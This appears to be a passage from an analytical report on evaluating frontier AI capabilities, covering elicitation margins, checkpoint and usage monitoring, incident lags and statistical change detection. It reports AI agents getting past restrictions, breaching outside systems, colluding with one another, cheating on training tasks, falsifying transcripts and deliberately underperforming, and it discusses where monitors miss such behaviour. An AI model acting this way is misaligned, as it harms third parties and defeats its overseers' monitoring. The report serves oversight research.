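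3. Add the newest methods one at a time and then together. Develop them on some of the tasks and score them on the rest, so that the gain doesn't come from tuning the scaffold to the test.
4. Chart the best score against the month in which each method became available, and work out the average gain per month.
5. Estimate how much the gain will be by the time the next round is over and safeguards are in place. Widen the next safety buffer by that amount.

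The Frontier Model Forum asks testers to use consistent protocols and proper controls when they compare models. The programme also uses these when it compares methods.

This example, with invented figures, shows how the last two steps work. A year ago, a developer tested a model on hacking tasks and found a time horizon of two hours. The developer now retests the model on the same tasks, adding one improvement at a time.

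| Set-up | Method available from | Time horizon | Added gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test, repeated | Month 0 | 2.0 hours | |
| With a larger token budget | Month 0 | 3.0 hours | 1.5× |
| With a new scaffold as well | Month 5 | 4.2 hours | 1.4× |
| With a new fine-tuning method as well | Month 10 | 4.8 hours | 1.14× |

The testers could have used the larger budget a year ago, so the factor of 1.5 measures how far they underestimated the model then. It belongs in e, the allowance for underestimates in the buffer condition, unless they use the larger budget from now on. The new scaffold and fine-tuning method raised the horizon from 3.0 to 4.8 hours, a factor of 1.6 in a year, or about 4% a month.

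The developer then tests a new model with all these improvements. The buffer must again cover a nine-month cycle. At the average rate, elicitation would add a factor of 1.6^(9/12) ≈ 1.42, so if the danger level is 40 hours, the developer should raise the alarm at about 28. But last year's two new methods appeared within five months of each other, so one nine-month period could contain a whole year's gain. A cautious developer would allow for the full 1.6 and raise the alarm at 25 hours.

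That is enough for a released model whose weights don't change. If the developer continues training, it also has to allow for improvement in the model itself. With a doubling time of seven months, nine months of training gives a factor of 2.4. Multiplying this by the factor for elicitation gives 3.9, which lowers the alarm level to about 10 hours. Multiplying the two is correct only if the doubling time comes from tests that used the same method throughout. If testers improved their methods, the trend already includes some of the gain from elicitation, and the developer would count that part twice.

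A developer that reran only an old model would probably set the next margin too low, so it should include at least one recent model. GPT-3.5 Turbo gained little from Naptime, and AISI found that newer models gain more from extra computation than older ones. The tasks also need to stay difficult. Once GPT-4 Turbo had full marks on the buffer overflow tests, a better method could not raise its score. And if the model now has internet access, it may find published solutions to old tasks.

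Barnett and Thiergart suggested in 2024 that future models might depend less on scaffolds, because developers would train them to act as agents. Astra's results partly support this, since it needed only a harness that preserved its reasoning, not elaborate software. But it still scored 36 points lower with the simpler harness at maximum effort, so evaluators can't yet assume that a strong model will show its full ability in any reasonable set-up.

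### When can evaluators stop?

Evaluators can stop testing once a model reaches the danger threshold, because a lower bound on its capability is then enough to require stronger safeguards. Deciding when to stop is harder if the model keeps falling short.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for tests that come close to drawing out everything the attackers OpenAI is worried about could get from the model. Testers therefore use the most capable settings, the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that almost never refuses. This is a sensible limit on how much testers should try, but it depends on who the attacker is. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluators can probably get more from a model than amateurs can, but may not match a state, whose abilities are secret.

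OpenAI calls a one-time result a lower bound even after all this effort, because scaffolds and other elicitation techniques keep improving. The company promises to follow these improvements and reassess its evaluations as needed, but its framework gives no schedule. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that such tests are meant to find an upper bound. The objection is fair, because a company that releases a model needs some idea of the most the model could do. Adding a measured allowance for later gains to the lower bound can provide that, although the result is a forecast and could be wrong.

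Evaluators often stop testing a model when its scores stop rising. AISI is trying to define the smallest informative budget for a test by checking whether models still complete harder tasks when given more computation. Some tests end before scores level off. When AISI gave Claude Mythos Preview 100 million tokens per attempt on its simulated networks, performance was still improving at that limit.

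A flattening curve can mislead testers about a model's limit. With the Standard harness, raising Astra's reasoning effort from medium to high added 16 points, the next step added less than 5, and the last added just over 3. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* notes that gains from longer reasoning typically level off. A tester might have concluded that Astra's limit was not far above 63%, but a different harness would have raised its score to nearly 100%. The curve flattened because the tester had nearly exhausted one method, so evaluators should try at least one very different set-up before they stop.

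Testers can also stop earlier if the model is far enough from danger. If the alarm level is 25 hours and a well-funded test finds a horizon of one hour, the testers would have to be wrong by a factor of 25 to miss a crossing. If the test finds 12 hours, a roughly twofold error is enough, and the sevenfold gain that AISI got from a larger budget shows that errors of this size are realistic. A low pass mark gives some of the same protection as a wide margin, because a better scaffold may well turn occasional success into regular success. Davidson and colleagues note that Anthropic's original policy counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and treated a threshold as met once the model passed half the tasks.

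A model may also underperform on purpose, in which case its score can be too low however long the evaluators continue.

### When the weights are public

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can still respond if it later discovers that a new scaffold makes the model dangerous. Davidson and colleagues suggest restricting the relevant features, limiting how often people can use the model, or blocking risky enhancements. In the worst case, the developer can withdraw the model. These measures don't undo harm that has already happened, but they prevent the new method from working on that model in future.

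Anyone who downloads or steals a model's weights can apply every later improvement in elicitation to it indefinitely. They can combine a scaffold from one year with a fine-tuning method from the next, and train the model to stop refusing. OpenAI's framework calls for testers to fine-tune a model themselves if the company plans to release its weights, because attackers will be able to do the same.

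A developer that releases weights therefore needs a much larger margin than one that can respond within nine months. In the invented example, elicitation improved the model by a factor of 1.6 in a year. If that continued for three years, the model would improve by a factor of 1.6³ ≈ 4.1, and one with a danger level of 40 hours would have to score below 10 hours on the day of release. The yearly gains may shrink before then. The developer could also argue that someone else will have published a stronger model within three years, so the old one will no longer add to the danger, but it has to decide whether to release before it knows if that will happen.

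Keeping a model's weights private doesn't contain every ability either, because customers can train another model on its answers. Davidson and colleagues include an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned a small model, Orca, on detailed explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Orca roughly matched ChatGPT on a broad range of tests, although ChatGPT had probably taken about ten times as much computation to train. A developer that cuts off access to its original model still can't withdraw a model that others have trained this way.

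## What can be watched between full evaluations, and how soon has it given warning?

Between full evaluations, developers can test checkpoints saved during training and review records of how staff and customers use a model. They can also read reports published by victims and investigators of attacks, and findings published by outside researchers. The EU code described above requires companies to monitor a model once it is on the market, but in 2026 much of the useful evidence appeared before release.

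### Tests on training checkpoints

A developer can run a short automatic test on each checkpoint it saves. If it tests one every week, an ability the test can detect goes unmeasured for half a week on average, compared with three months on a six-month schedule. The tasks and scaffold stay the same, so a jump in scores is easy to see. Checkpoints of the same model can differ a good deal, as AISI found when it tested two from Claude Mythos Preview.

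These tests share the weaknesses of other light tests and have some of their own. A checkpoint from before post-training may fail because it can't yet use tools or follow instructions, so an ability can seem to arrive all at once when post-training begins. Once training ends, there are no new checkpoints to test, and the tests don't measure what the model can do with scaffolds that people build later.

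A developer can also study the records of a model's many task attempts during reinforcement learning. OpenAI reviewed such records after its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Its technical report describes training runs that contributed to the unreleased research model mainly responsible. Cheating on tasks and probing of unrelated computer systems both became more common during training. Tracking only the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents would have missed a sharp rise in the more serious kind, such as sharing data, because the overall rate stayed roughly flat.

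OpenAI found these trends in hindsight, knowing what to look for and using methods it had improved since the incident, so staff might not have recognised the warning in the records at the time. The trends also describe what the model tended to do rather than what it could do. The two are related, because a model that probes its surroundings more often gets more chances to succeed, and training had rewarded some of the successes.

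Automatic scores can overstate or understate what a model can do. In one training task, an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. It got hold of the original, copied it and received the reward. A developer looking only at the score would have credited the model with a programming skill it hadn't shown, and might have missed its hacking skill.

ExploitGym, the hacking test that OpenAI's models were taking in July, may make models look less able than they are. Of its 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model in OpenAI's tests, and the test's creators say that some tasks may be impossible. If all 198 are, the highest score a model can get without cheating is 78%. A checkpoint that scored 75% would then be three points below the maximum, although it would appear to be 25 points below it.

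### Records of internal use

Staff who use a model before its release give it real work and real tools, often for longer than a test would allow. Because the model runs on the company's own computers, the company can record everything and monitor continuously.

OpenAI discovered problems this way in a model it had built to work alone for very long periods. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company's existing tests had missed them. Earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they met a restriction, but the new model often kept looking for a way round it. In one case, it published its results on a public website, although its instructions allowed it to post them only on the company's internal messaging service. It had worked for about an hour to get past the restriction.

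OpenAI paused access to the model and turned the failures into new tests. It also built a monitor that follows a whole session, because a series of actions can lead to something forbidden even when each one looks acceptable. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier sessions, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor.

The replay is only modest evidence that the monitor works. OpenAI had designed the safeguards in response to these same failures, replayed only a small set of them, and reported no detection rate. A model may also act differently when someone repeats a session. A better test would use failures that the designers had never seen.

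Even a good monitor covers only the work it is connected to. On 20 July, OpenAI published its account of the long-horizon model and stated that it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since it began restoring access several weeks earlier. That same day, its staff found evidence that OpenAI models had probably broken into Hugging Face. The statement and the finding can both be true, because the models that attacked Hugging Face were taking a hacking test. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring of models' written reasoning on internal coding and paid less attention to research runs.

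OpenAI has since extended this monitoring to reinforcement learning and evaluations, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after a monitor flags something. It estimates that the current system would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. The page would have come on about 10 July, ten days before the company made the connection. The estimate is plausible because the agents wrote very openly in their reasoning about what they were doing. But OpenAI made the estimate after the event and published no false alarm rate with it.

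A later review by OpenAI covered billions of training and evaluation runs, and at that scale even a low false alarm rate produces many false alarms. Suppose a monitor checks two billion runs, 20 of which contain something serious, and raises a false alarm in one run in a million. Even if it catches all 20, staff will receive about 2,000 false alarms, and only about 1% of the alarms will be real. OpenAI keeps the load manageable by paging staff at any hour only for the most severe alerts, but this works only if the monitor rates severity correctly.

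The records may also be wrong. OpenAI reports that it observed attempts to manipulate records of tool use, but that none affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found small-scale falsification by agents in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. The two findings may concern different sets of records. A transcript is weaker evidence if the model had any chance to alter it.

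Wijk and his co-authors, two from METR and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research, also saw no sign that the agents were trying to alter their written reasoning. That made it much easier to follow what had happened, but developers can't count on future models behaving the same way.

### What customers' use can show

A company that serves a model to the public has a far larger set of records, but its staff can't read millions of private conversations. Anthropic's *Clio* (Tamkin and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which a model summarises each conversation, leaving out personal details. Software then groups similar summaries, and a model describes each group. Analysts see the descriptions, and the system drops groups that are too small to protect the people in them. Anthropic applied Clio to a million conversations, and also used it to find a network of accounts producing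 spam, which was hard to spot one conversation at a time.

A company could run this kind of analysis daily or weekly. The signal would be a new group of tasks or fast growth in an existing one.

Such data show what people attempt, which can be much less than a model can do. Suppose customers have N conversations in a week, a fraction a of them involve a particular dangerous task, and the model succeeds in a fraction s of those. The expected number of successes is

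N × a × s

If one in every two million conversations includes an attempt at the task and the model succeeds 60% of the time, ten million conversations would contain five attempts and three successes. If the system drops groups with fewer than, say, 50 people, the analysts won't see any of these attempts. If nobody attempts the task, the data contain no information about the success rate, even if the model would succeed every time.

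The attempts aren't a random sample either. Most people ask for things they expect a model to be good at, so use tends to follow ability after a delay. Attackers may avoid a service they know the company monitors and use a downloaded model instead. When a model refuses a request, the record shows that someone was interested but not whether the model could have helped. The company also rarely learns whether an answer worked. OpenAI could count its successful protein designs only because someone had made the proteins.

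Customers also see a model at its most restrained. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI measured how often a model attacked systems outside its task during a hacking test. In early experiments, using the harness and instructions from OpenAI's coding product could cut the rate to less than 1% of the rate in a typical research set-up. A developer that studied only customers' sessions would therefore see very little of what the same weights could do without those instructions.

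Use can also rise for reasons unrelated to ability, such as a lower price or a news story. Usage data are therefore poor evidence that a model has crossed a threshold, and no evidence that it hasn't. They are more helpful for finding gaps in the tests. If many customers start using a model to plan chemistry experiments, for example, evaluators can check whether their tests cover that.

### Incident and threat reports

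An incident report describes something that went wrong, and a threat report describes how attackers have been using a model. Both can provide strong evidence, because the model has done something in the real world, not only in a test. But both come late, because someone has to notice the attack, realise that an AI system carried it out, work out which one, and decide to tell others before a report appears.

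Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), published that November, described a spying operation in which attackers had used Claude against about 30 organisations. The company had detected the operation in mid-September and could respond then, but other developers and the public had to wait two months for the details.

Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems before OpenAI did. On 16 July it disclosed that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent, though it did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its data. On 20 July, OpenAI staff following up an alert about their own systems found Hugging Face login details among files that OpenAI's agents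 had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face had already replaced some of those login details, and its investigators had come across the name of an OpenAI server. Neither company could identify the attacker until they compared their evidence.

Companies choose whether to disclose incidents. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed an attack by its agents on a German wiki only after Reuters had revealed it. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that any of its lawyers had pressured them. The company's statement did not give the date it learned of the attack, so outsiders can't calculate the lag. OpenAI also made the fair point that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents, which is a good reason to create one.

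In June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending also broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. It retrieved some data that was not public. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August. On 10 September the company emailed a government address for tip-offs from the public. Staff found the message about 36 hours later and did not confirm the weakness in the website until 15 September.

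The email came 84 days after the breach. OpenAI didn't know what its agent had done for up to 55 of those days, and for at least 29 it knew but hadn't told the Australian government. Better monitoring would have shortened only the time OpenAI took to find out.

### Findings by outside researchers

Outside researchers can find a new ability at any time, and they far outnumber the evaluators at any one company. Project Naptime and the ARC-AGI-3 harnesses, described above, both showed that existing models could do more than earlier tests had suggested. But outsiders can say little about a model that a company has kept to itself, because they usually can't study it.

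They may also see an important event without the context that explains it. OpenAI's long-horizon model published its results while taking part in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already read it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. The contestants could see that the method worked, but they couldn't tell from the method alone that an unreleased AI model had written it and had got past a restriction to post it.

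Researchers can learn more if a company gives them access. Wijk and colleagues spent six days in total at OpenAI and received more than a thousand full transcripts. They concluded that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Together, the agents did things that one agent of similar ability probably couldn't have done even with a very long time to work, so a test of a single copy would not have shown what the group could do.

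The investigation was thorough on the points it covered, but narrow. It left out the earlier incidents in training, and the investigators couldn't check OpenAI's own report because they hadn't seen it. OpenAI could remove non-public information, but the investigators say they noted every removal that was important to their conclusions. They published on 26 August, 44 days after the intrusion ended.

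METR has also called for independent investigations of this kind to look for causes. According to The Decoder, it wants investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, whether it emerged suddenly, and whether the developer's planned remedies would work. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. Investigations are therefore too slow to give the first warning, and are more useful for explaining which ability the evaluators had missed.

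### How quickly did anyone notice in 2026?

The table covers five events from 2026. The last column shows whether the ability involved was new, known to developers but not measured, or known but used by the model in an unexpected way. In the last case, the developer failed to contain or supervise the model, but didn't fail to detect a capability.

| Event | When it happened | Who noticed, and when | Lag | Ability |
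|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's long-horizon model gets past restrictions | During internal use, on dates OpenAI did not give | OpenAI, from monitored internal use; disclosed 20 July | Unknown | Known but unmeasured |
| Intrusion at Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, by 13 July; OpenAI traced it to its own models on 20 July | 2 days for Hugging Face, 9 for OpenAI | Known but unmeasured |
| Breach of the Medicare statistics website | 18 June | OpenAI, in August, from a review of old runs | 44–55 days | Known, used unexpectedly |
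| Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations | From April | Anthropic; disclosed 30 July | Up to 4 months from the first event to disclosure | Probably known, used unexpectedly |
| GPT-6 Astra reaches the Critical threshold in cybersecurity | Unknown | OpenAI, from capability tests; suspected by 7 August, announced 1 September | Unknown; 25 days from suspicion to announcement | New |

All five took place inside the companies, during training, testing or staff use. Analysis of customers' conversations could not have revealed any of them.

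The table can include only events that somebody eventually noticed, so its lags probably make monitoring look better than it is. More events may be found. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI is reviewing its agents' tests as far back as November 2025. Any incident it finds from that month will have a lag of most of a year.

#### The long-horizon model

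OpenAI had designed this model to work for a long time, but its tests dated from a period of shorter tasks and didn't show what the model would do with the extra time. What staff saw was partly a difference in behaviour, because the model kept going where others gave up. But the model also showed a new ability when it found a weakness that earlier models had not managed to find. The tests had missed this ability, and OpenAI caught it by monitoring internal use while few people had access.

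OpenAI's account doesn't date the failures or the pause, so the lag between them is unknown. By 20 July the company had paused the model, built new tests and safeguards, and run it again for several weeks, so it must have noticed the problems well before it reported them.

#### Hugging Face

The nine-day lag for Hugging Face depends on starting the clock at the intrusion. There had been earlier signs, and OpenAI had seen several of them:

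| Date | What happened | Days until OpenAI made the connection on 20 July |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission, and an internal team sees signs of this at around the same time | 55 |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert, and staff trace the activity to a hacking test | 23 |
| 5 July | A second alert leads staff to a serious compromise of an internal service | 15 |
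| 11 July | The intrusion into Hugging Face's live systems begins | 9 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | 4 |
| 19 July | A third alert leads to the investigation that makes the connection | 1 |

The security tools gave a warning two weeks before the intrusion. On 27 June, the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July they took the damaged service offline, and OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July after making repairs. US congressman Greg Casar complained in a letter to OpenAI that it had let evaluations continue after both alerts. That is accurate for June, but in July the evaluations stopped briefly. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others.

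OpenAI's explanation is that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents didn't know the agents were communicating, or didn't see why it mattered. Staff treated the July alert as a security fault in one service and fixed that fault. They could also have treated the alert as evidence of what the models could now do, and so as a reason to test them in groups.

Hugging Face was quicker. Dubach, summarising its timeline, dates the first recovered action in the campaign to 9 July, the entry into the company's live systems to 11 July and the end of the agents' access to 13 July. Hugging Face had the advantage of seeing an attack on its own systems, which it had good reason to treat as hostile, while OpenAI's staff were watching a hacking test, where some hacking is normal.

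OpenAI already knew the separate skills existed. It had placed GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, at its High threshold in cybersecurity, and it was measuring the research model's hacking ability when the intrusion happened. But it had not measured what hundreds of copies could do together. The intrusion was therefore partly a failure to detect a capability and partly a failure of containment.

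A trigger based on training computation would probably not have helped. OpenAI's summary of the incident describes the research model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. If the two took similar amounts of computation to train, the research model would have fallen far short of the twofold or fourfold increase that the early company policies used as a trigger.

#### Medicare and Anthropic's evaluations

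The Medicare breach has the longest lag that anyone can calculate with some confidence, but it is the weakest evidence of new abilities. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told an Australian inquiry that the breaches of government websites were "not super sophisticated". He had an interest in playing them down, but his description fits the other known facts. OpenAI already knew that its models could hack, and the agent was running without the safeguards of a public model. Evaluators had no reason to be surprised that it could break into a poorly protected website, though they would have been surprised that it did so while researching medical spending.

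OpenAI found the breach because the Hugging Face incident had prompted it to search its old records. Without that search, the record of 18 June might have stayed unread. Continuous recording doesn't shorten the lag unless a person or software examines the records soon afterwards.

Anthropic's case is similar. On 30 July it disclosed that Claude models had breached three real organisations during evaluations it had set up wrongly, according to Anadolu Agency. The earliest breach dated from April, up to four months before the disclosure, though Anthropic may have discovered the breaches before it disclosed them. The company was testing the models' hacking ability, so it presumably expected them to be able to hack, but it hadn't expected them to reach real targets.

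#### GPT-6 Astra

Astra is the only one of the five cases in which evaluators were looking for a new dangerous ability and found it. OpenAI announced its final judgement two days before it began releasing the model. That was early enough for the risk of misuse by customers. For risks inside the company, the relevant date is when a checkpoint first had the ability, and OpenAI has not published that date.

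On 19 July, agents running another unreleased model in Astra's family gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own research systems. This was 19 days before OpenAI's statement about Astra and 44 days before its final judgement. The two models had different post-training, so the incident couldn't establish what Astra could do, but it was a good reason to test Astra before the next scheduled round.

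## How can a change in trend be told from a stray result?

When AISI tested two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, its simulated network attack, the earlier one finished 3 of 10 attempts and the later one finished 6. A score that doubles between rounds could be a good reason to start a full evaluation early, but it may just be noise, meaning that one checkpoint was luckier in its attempts. The test may also have changed, for example because evaluators added tasks or rewrote the scaffold. The more worrying possibility is a regime shift, a lasting change in the pace of progress, after which the old trend no longer predicts new results.

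Evaluators can check for noise by repeating the test on the same model. They can check whether a change in the test affected the result by running old models on the new version. A change in trend takes longer to confirm because evaluators must wait for later models to see whether it lasts.

### Three successes or six

Fisher's exact test gives the chance that luck alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. The two checkpoints succeeded 9 times in 20 attempts. If they were equally capable, any ten of those attempts could have belonged to the earlier checkpoint, and there are 184,756 ways to choose ten from 20. In 68,332 of them, the successes divide at least as unevenly as 3 and 6, so

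p = 68,332 / 184,756 ≈ 0.37

Researchers usually call a difference significant only if p is below 0.05. The later checkpoint would have needed 9 successes to meet that threshold against the earlier checkpoint's 3 in 10.

This doesn't show that the checkpoints were equally capable, because ten attempts each are too few to tell. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, an evaluator would get a significant result only about 12% of the time, a chance known as the test's power. Raising the power to 80% would take about 42 attempts per checkpoint by the usual approximation, or about 49 with Fisher's stricter test. Smaller differences need many more attempts, such as about 356 per checkpoint to tell 30% from 40% at the same power.

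A developer can afford 42 attempts. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run on AISI's harder Zero Energy range cost $168, and at that price 42 attempts would cost about $7,000.

But extra attempts at one task can't show whether that task happens to suit one model. *How to game the METR plot* points out that in 2025 the best models' time horizons lay between one and four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. A developer that trained its model on similar problems, even by accident, could have greatly increased the model's measured time horizon.

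*You're gonna need a bigger boat* objects that METR's confidence intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months later and was obviously better. This objection is only partly fair, because METR's intervals allow for the chance that different tasks would have given different results. When two models attempt the same tasks, evaluators can remove much of that uncertainty by comparing them task by task.

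Watching many tests at once adds false alarms, just as frequent testing does. With 20 independent tests, each with a cut-off of 0.05, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

### Adding up small deviations

Evaluators who test every new model can look at a whole series of results, and several small surprises in a row can mean more than one large one. Engineers use the cumulative sum method, or CUSUM, to watch for such runs in factory production. For each new result, evaluators take the difference from the score that the old trend predicted and divide it by the standard deviation, the typical size of such differences. This gives a deviation, z. They subtract an allowance, k, so that ordinary variation doesn't build up, and add the rest to a running total that can't fall below zero:

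Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + zₙ − k)

CUSUM charts raise an alarm when the total passes a limit, h. Common settings are k = 0.5 and h = 4. In the invented series below, the pace of progress changes after the second model. The last two columns belong to a different method, explained after CUSUM.

| Model | Deviation z | CUSUM total | Probability of a change, 5% prior | Probability of a change, 1% prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
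| 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 4% | 1% |
| 2 | −0.6 | 0 | 3% | 1% |
| 3 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 18% | 4% |
| 4 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 29% | 7% |
| 5 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 59% | 21% |
| 6 | 0.2 | 2.1 | 54% | 17% |
| 7 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 83% | 44% |
| 8 | 1.3 | 4.2 | 92% | 64% |

No single result reaches two standard deviations above the trend, but the CUSUM total passes 4 at the eighth model. If results shift upwards by one standard deviation, CUSUM with these settings raises an alarm after about 8 observations on average. Waiting for a single result three standard deviations above the trend would take about 44 observations on average.

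When nothing has changed, CUSUM gives a false alarm about once in 168 observations if evaluators watch for slowdowns as well as speed-ups, and half as often if they watch only for speed-ups.

A factory can collect eight observations quickly, but new AI models arrive slowly. If a record-setting model appears every seven weeks, detection takes more than a year on average. Epoch AI's capabilities index had eleven records in the 84 weeks between April 2024 and November 2025, a slightly slower pace.

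At that rate, 168 observations would take more than 22 years, so evaluators can accept many more false alarms to detect a change sooner. With a limit of 2, they would notice the same shift after four or five models, or about seven months, and get a false alarm of a speed-up about once every five years.

A faster pace also puts each new model further above the old trend than the one before. If the deviations grow by half a standard deviation with each model and there is no noise, the total passes 4 at the fifth model.

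CUSUM assumes that the errors in different results are independent. If a new scaffold raises every score, the cumulative sum will climb just as it would after a real change in trend, so evaluators first have to rule out a change in how the models were tested.

### What the prior assumes

Bayesian change-point detection gives a probability where CUSUM gives an alarm. Evaluators begin with a prior, q, which in the simplest version is the chance that the pace changes just before any given model. They then update the odds that a change has happened after each result. If a change would raise results by one standard deviation, and errors follow a normal distribution, the rule is

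Oₙ = (Oₙ₋₁ + q) / (1 − q) × e^(zₙ − 0.5)

Here O is the odds, starting at zero. The exponent is the amount CUSUM adds to its total. A CUSUM total of 4 therefore means the results since the total last left zero are e⁴ ≈ 55 times as likely under the new pace as under the old one.

The last two columns of the table apply this rule with priors of 5% and 1%. With a 5% prior, evaluators expect a change about once in 20 models, or every two to three years at one model every seven weeks. With a 1% prior, they expect one about once in 100 models, or every 13 years. After eight identical results, an evaluator who started at 5% is 92% sure of a change, and one who started at 1% is 64% sure.

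Changes of pace in AI have been too rare to show which prior is right. This version also assumes that a change is equally likely before every model, happens all at once and has a known size. A fuller version can consider many possible sizes, but someone still has to decide how likely each one is. The prior can be useful when evaluators know something the scores don't show. For example, they have good reason to raise it if a developer has just adopted a new training method.

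### When the instrument changes

METR's time horizons show how far a trend can move when only the instrument changes. In January 2026, METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and moved to different testing software. METR (2026) gives the resulting doubling times from three starting dates:

| Models released since | Doubling time, old suite | Doubling time, new suite |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 197 days |
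| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR didn't rerun its oldest models, so the 197-day figure combines old and new estimates.

With either suite, a later starting date gives a faster trend. An acceleration would produce this pattern, but the estimates for later periods are based on fewer models. An analyst who tries several starting dates and reports the fastest trend will also sometimes find a speed-up that isn't real. The analyst should choose the date by a rule set in advance, or use a method that accounts for having tried several dates.

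METR's new task suite shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth, although METR tested mostly the same models with both suites. Its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty. It also ran some models with both the old and new software and found that the software accounted for relatively little of the change.

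In March METR corrected a statistical error that had exaggerated the growth in models' time horizons. Its method had made the curve relating task length to success too shallow, which raised the 50% horizons of strong models and tended to lower those of weak ones. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

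The choice of tasks can matter even more. When METR left out the tasks it had made public, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 12 hours to just over 7, mainly because the model had done very well on five public research-engineering tasks. Most other models' results changed by only 5–10%. If the horizon of its predecessor, Opus 4.5, stayed near five hours, the increase between the two models shrinks from 2.4× to about 1.4×. METR found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised the tasks, so its success on them was probably real, but a handful of tasks produced much of the apparent break in the trend.

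The method can even produce a shorter time horizon for a model that does better. METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon as if the model had succeeded at every task under 15 minutes, and the result dropped from 12 hours to 9. The extra successes made the fitted curve steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length. Lee (2026) concluded in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be real or a statistical artefact.

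GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended on how METR (2026) scored cheating. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the answer. When METR counted cheating as failure, the horizon was 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40. Discarding those attempts raised it to 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400, and counting them as successes raised it to more than 270 hours. The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest, a difference equal to 18 months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months.

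METR considered none of the three figures robust. It relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far beyond its rivals. That was a reasonable use of a prior, but an analyst attached to the old trend could use the same reasoning to dismiss a real change in trend.

### The break of April 2024

In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI estimated when the pace of progress changed. It fitted two straight lines, joined at a break, to the 17 record scores on its index between December 2021 and December 2025. It tried 5,000 possible dates for the break and chose the one that gave the smallest errors, 8 April 2024. The index rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year after it.

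A line with a bend always fits at least as well as a straight one, so Epoch AI penalised the bent line for its extra flexibility. The data still favoured the bent line by a Bayes factor of 5.7, which should raise a prior probability of a break from 50% to 85%, or from 10% to 39%. This evidence is good but not overwhelming. The 90% confidence intervals run from 1.3× to 3.1× for the speed-up and from March 2023 to August 2024 for the date of the break.

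Only six of the 17 records came before the break. Between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3 Opus in February 2024, the record rose by less than one point. If that was an unusually slow year, the later speed-up looks larger than it was.

The analysis used data up to December 2025, so its report of the break came about 20 months after the estimated date. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025) and their METR co-authors had already noted in the March 2025 paper that introduced time horizons that the trend might have accelerated in 2024.

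Evaluators could in principle have detected the change much sooner. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which describes the method behind Epoch AI's index, tested a detector on simulated data. The detector fits two lines and raises an alarm if the later slope exceeds the earlier one by a set ratio. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling of the pace of progress within two to three months. Raising the noise from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long.

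The detector also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulations with no acceleration. If the pace doubled in one period out of five and the detector caught every doubling, only two in five alarms would be real. The paper recommends using the detector only to decide what to investigate further.

On the real data, the detector also placed the break in April 2024, but it measured a speed-up of 1.95×. This was below the alarm threshold of 2×, so it would not have raised an alarm even with all the data. Detection within two to three months also looks optimistic for the real series, because only three record-setting models came out in the first five months after the break.

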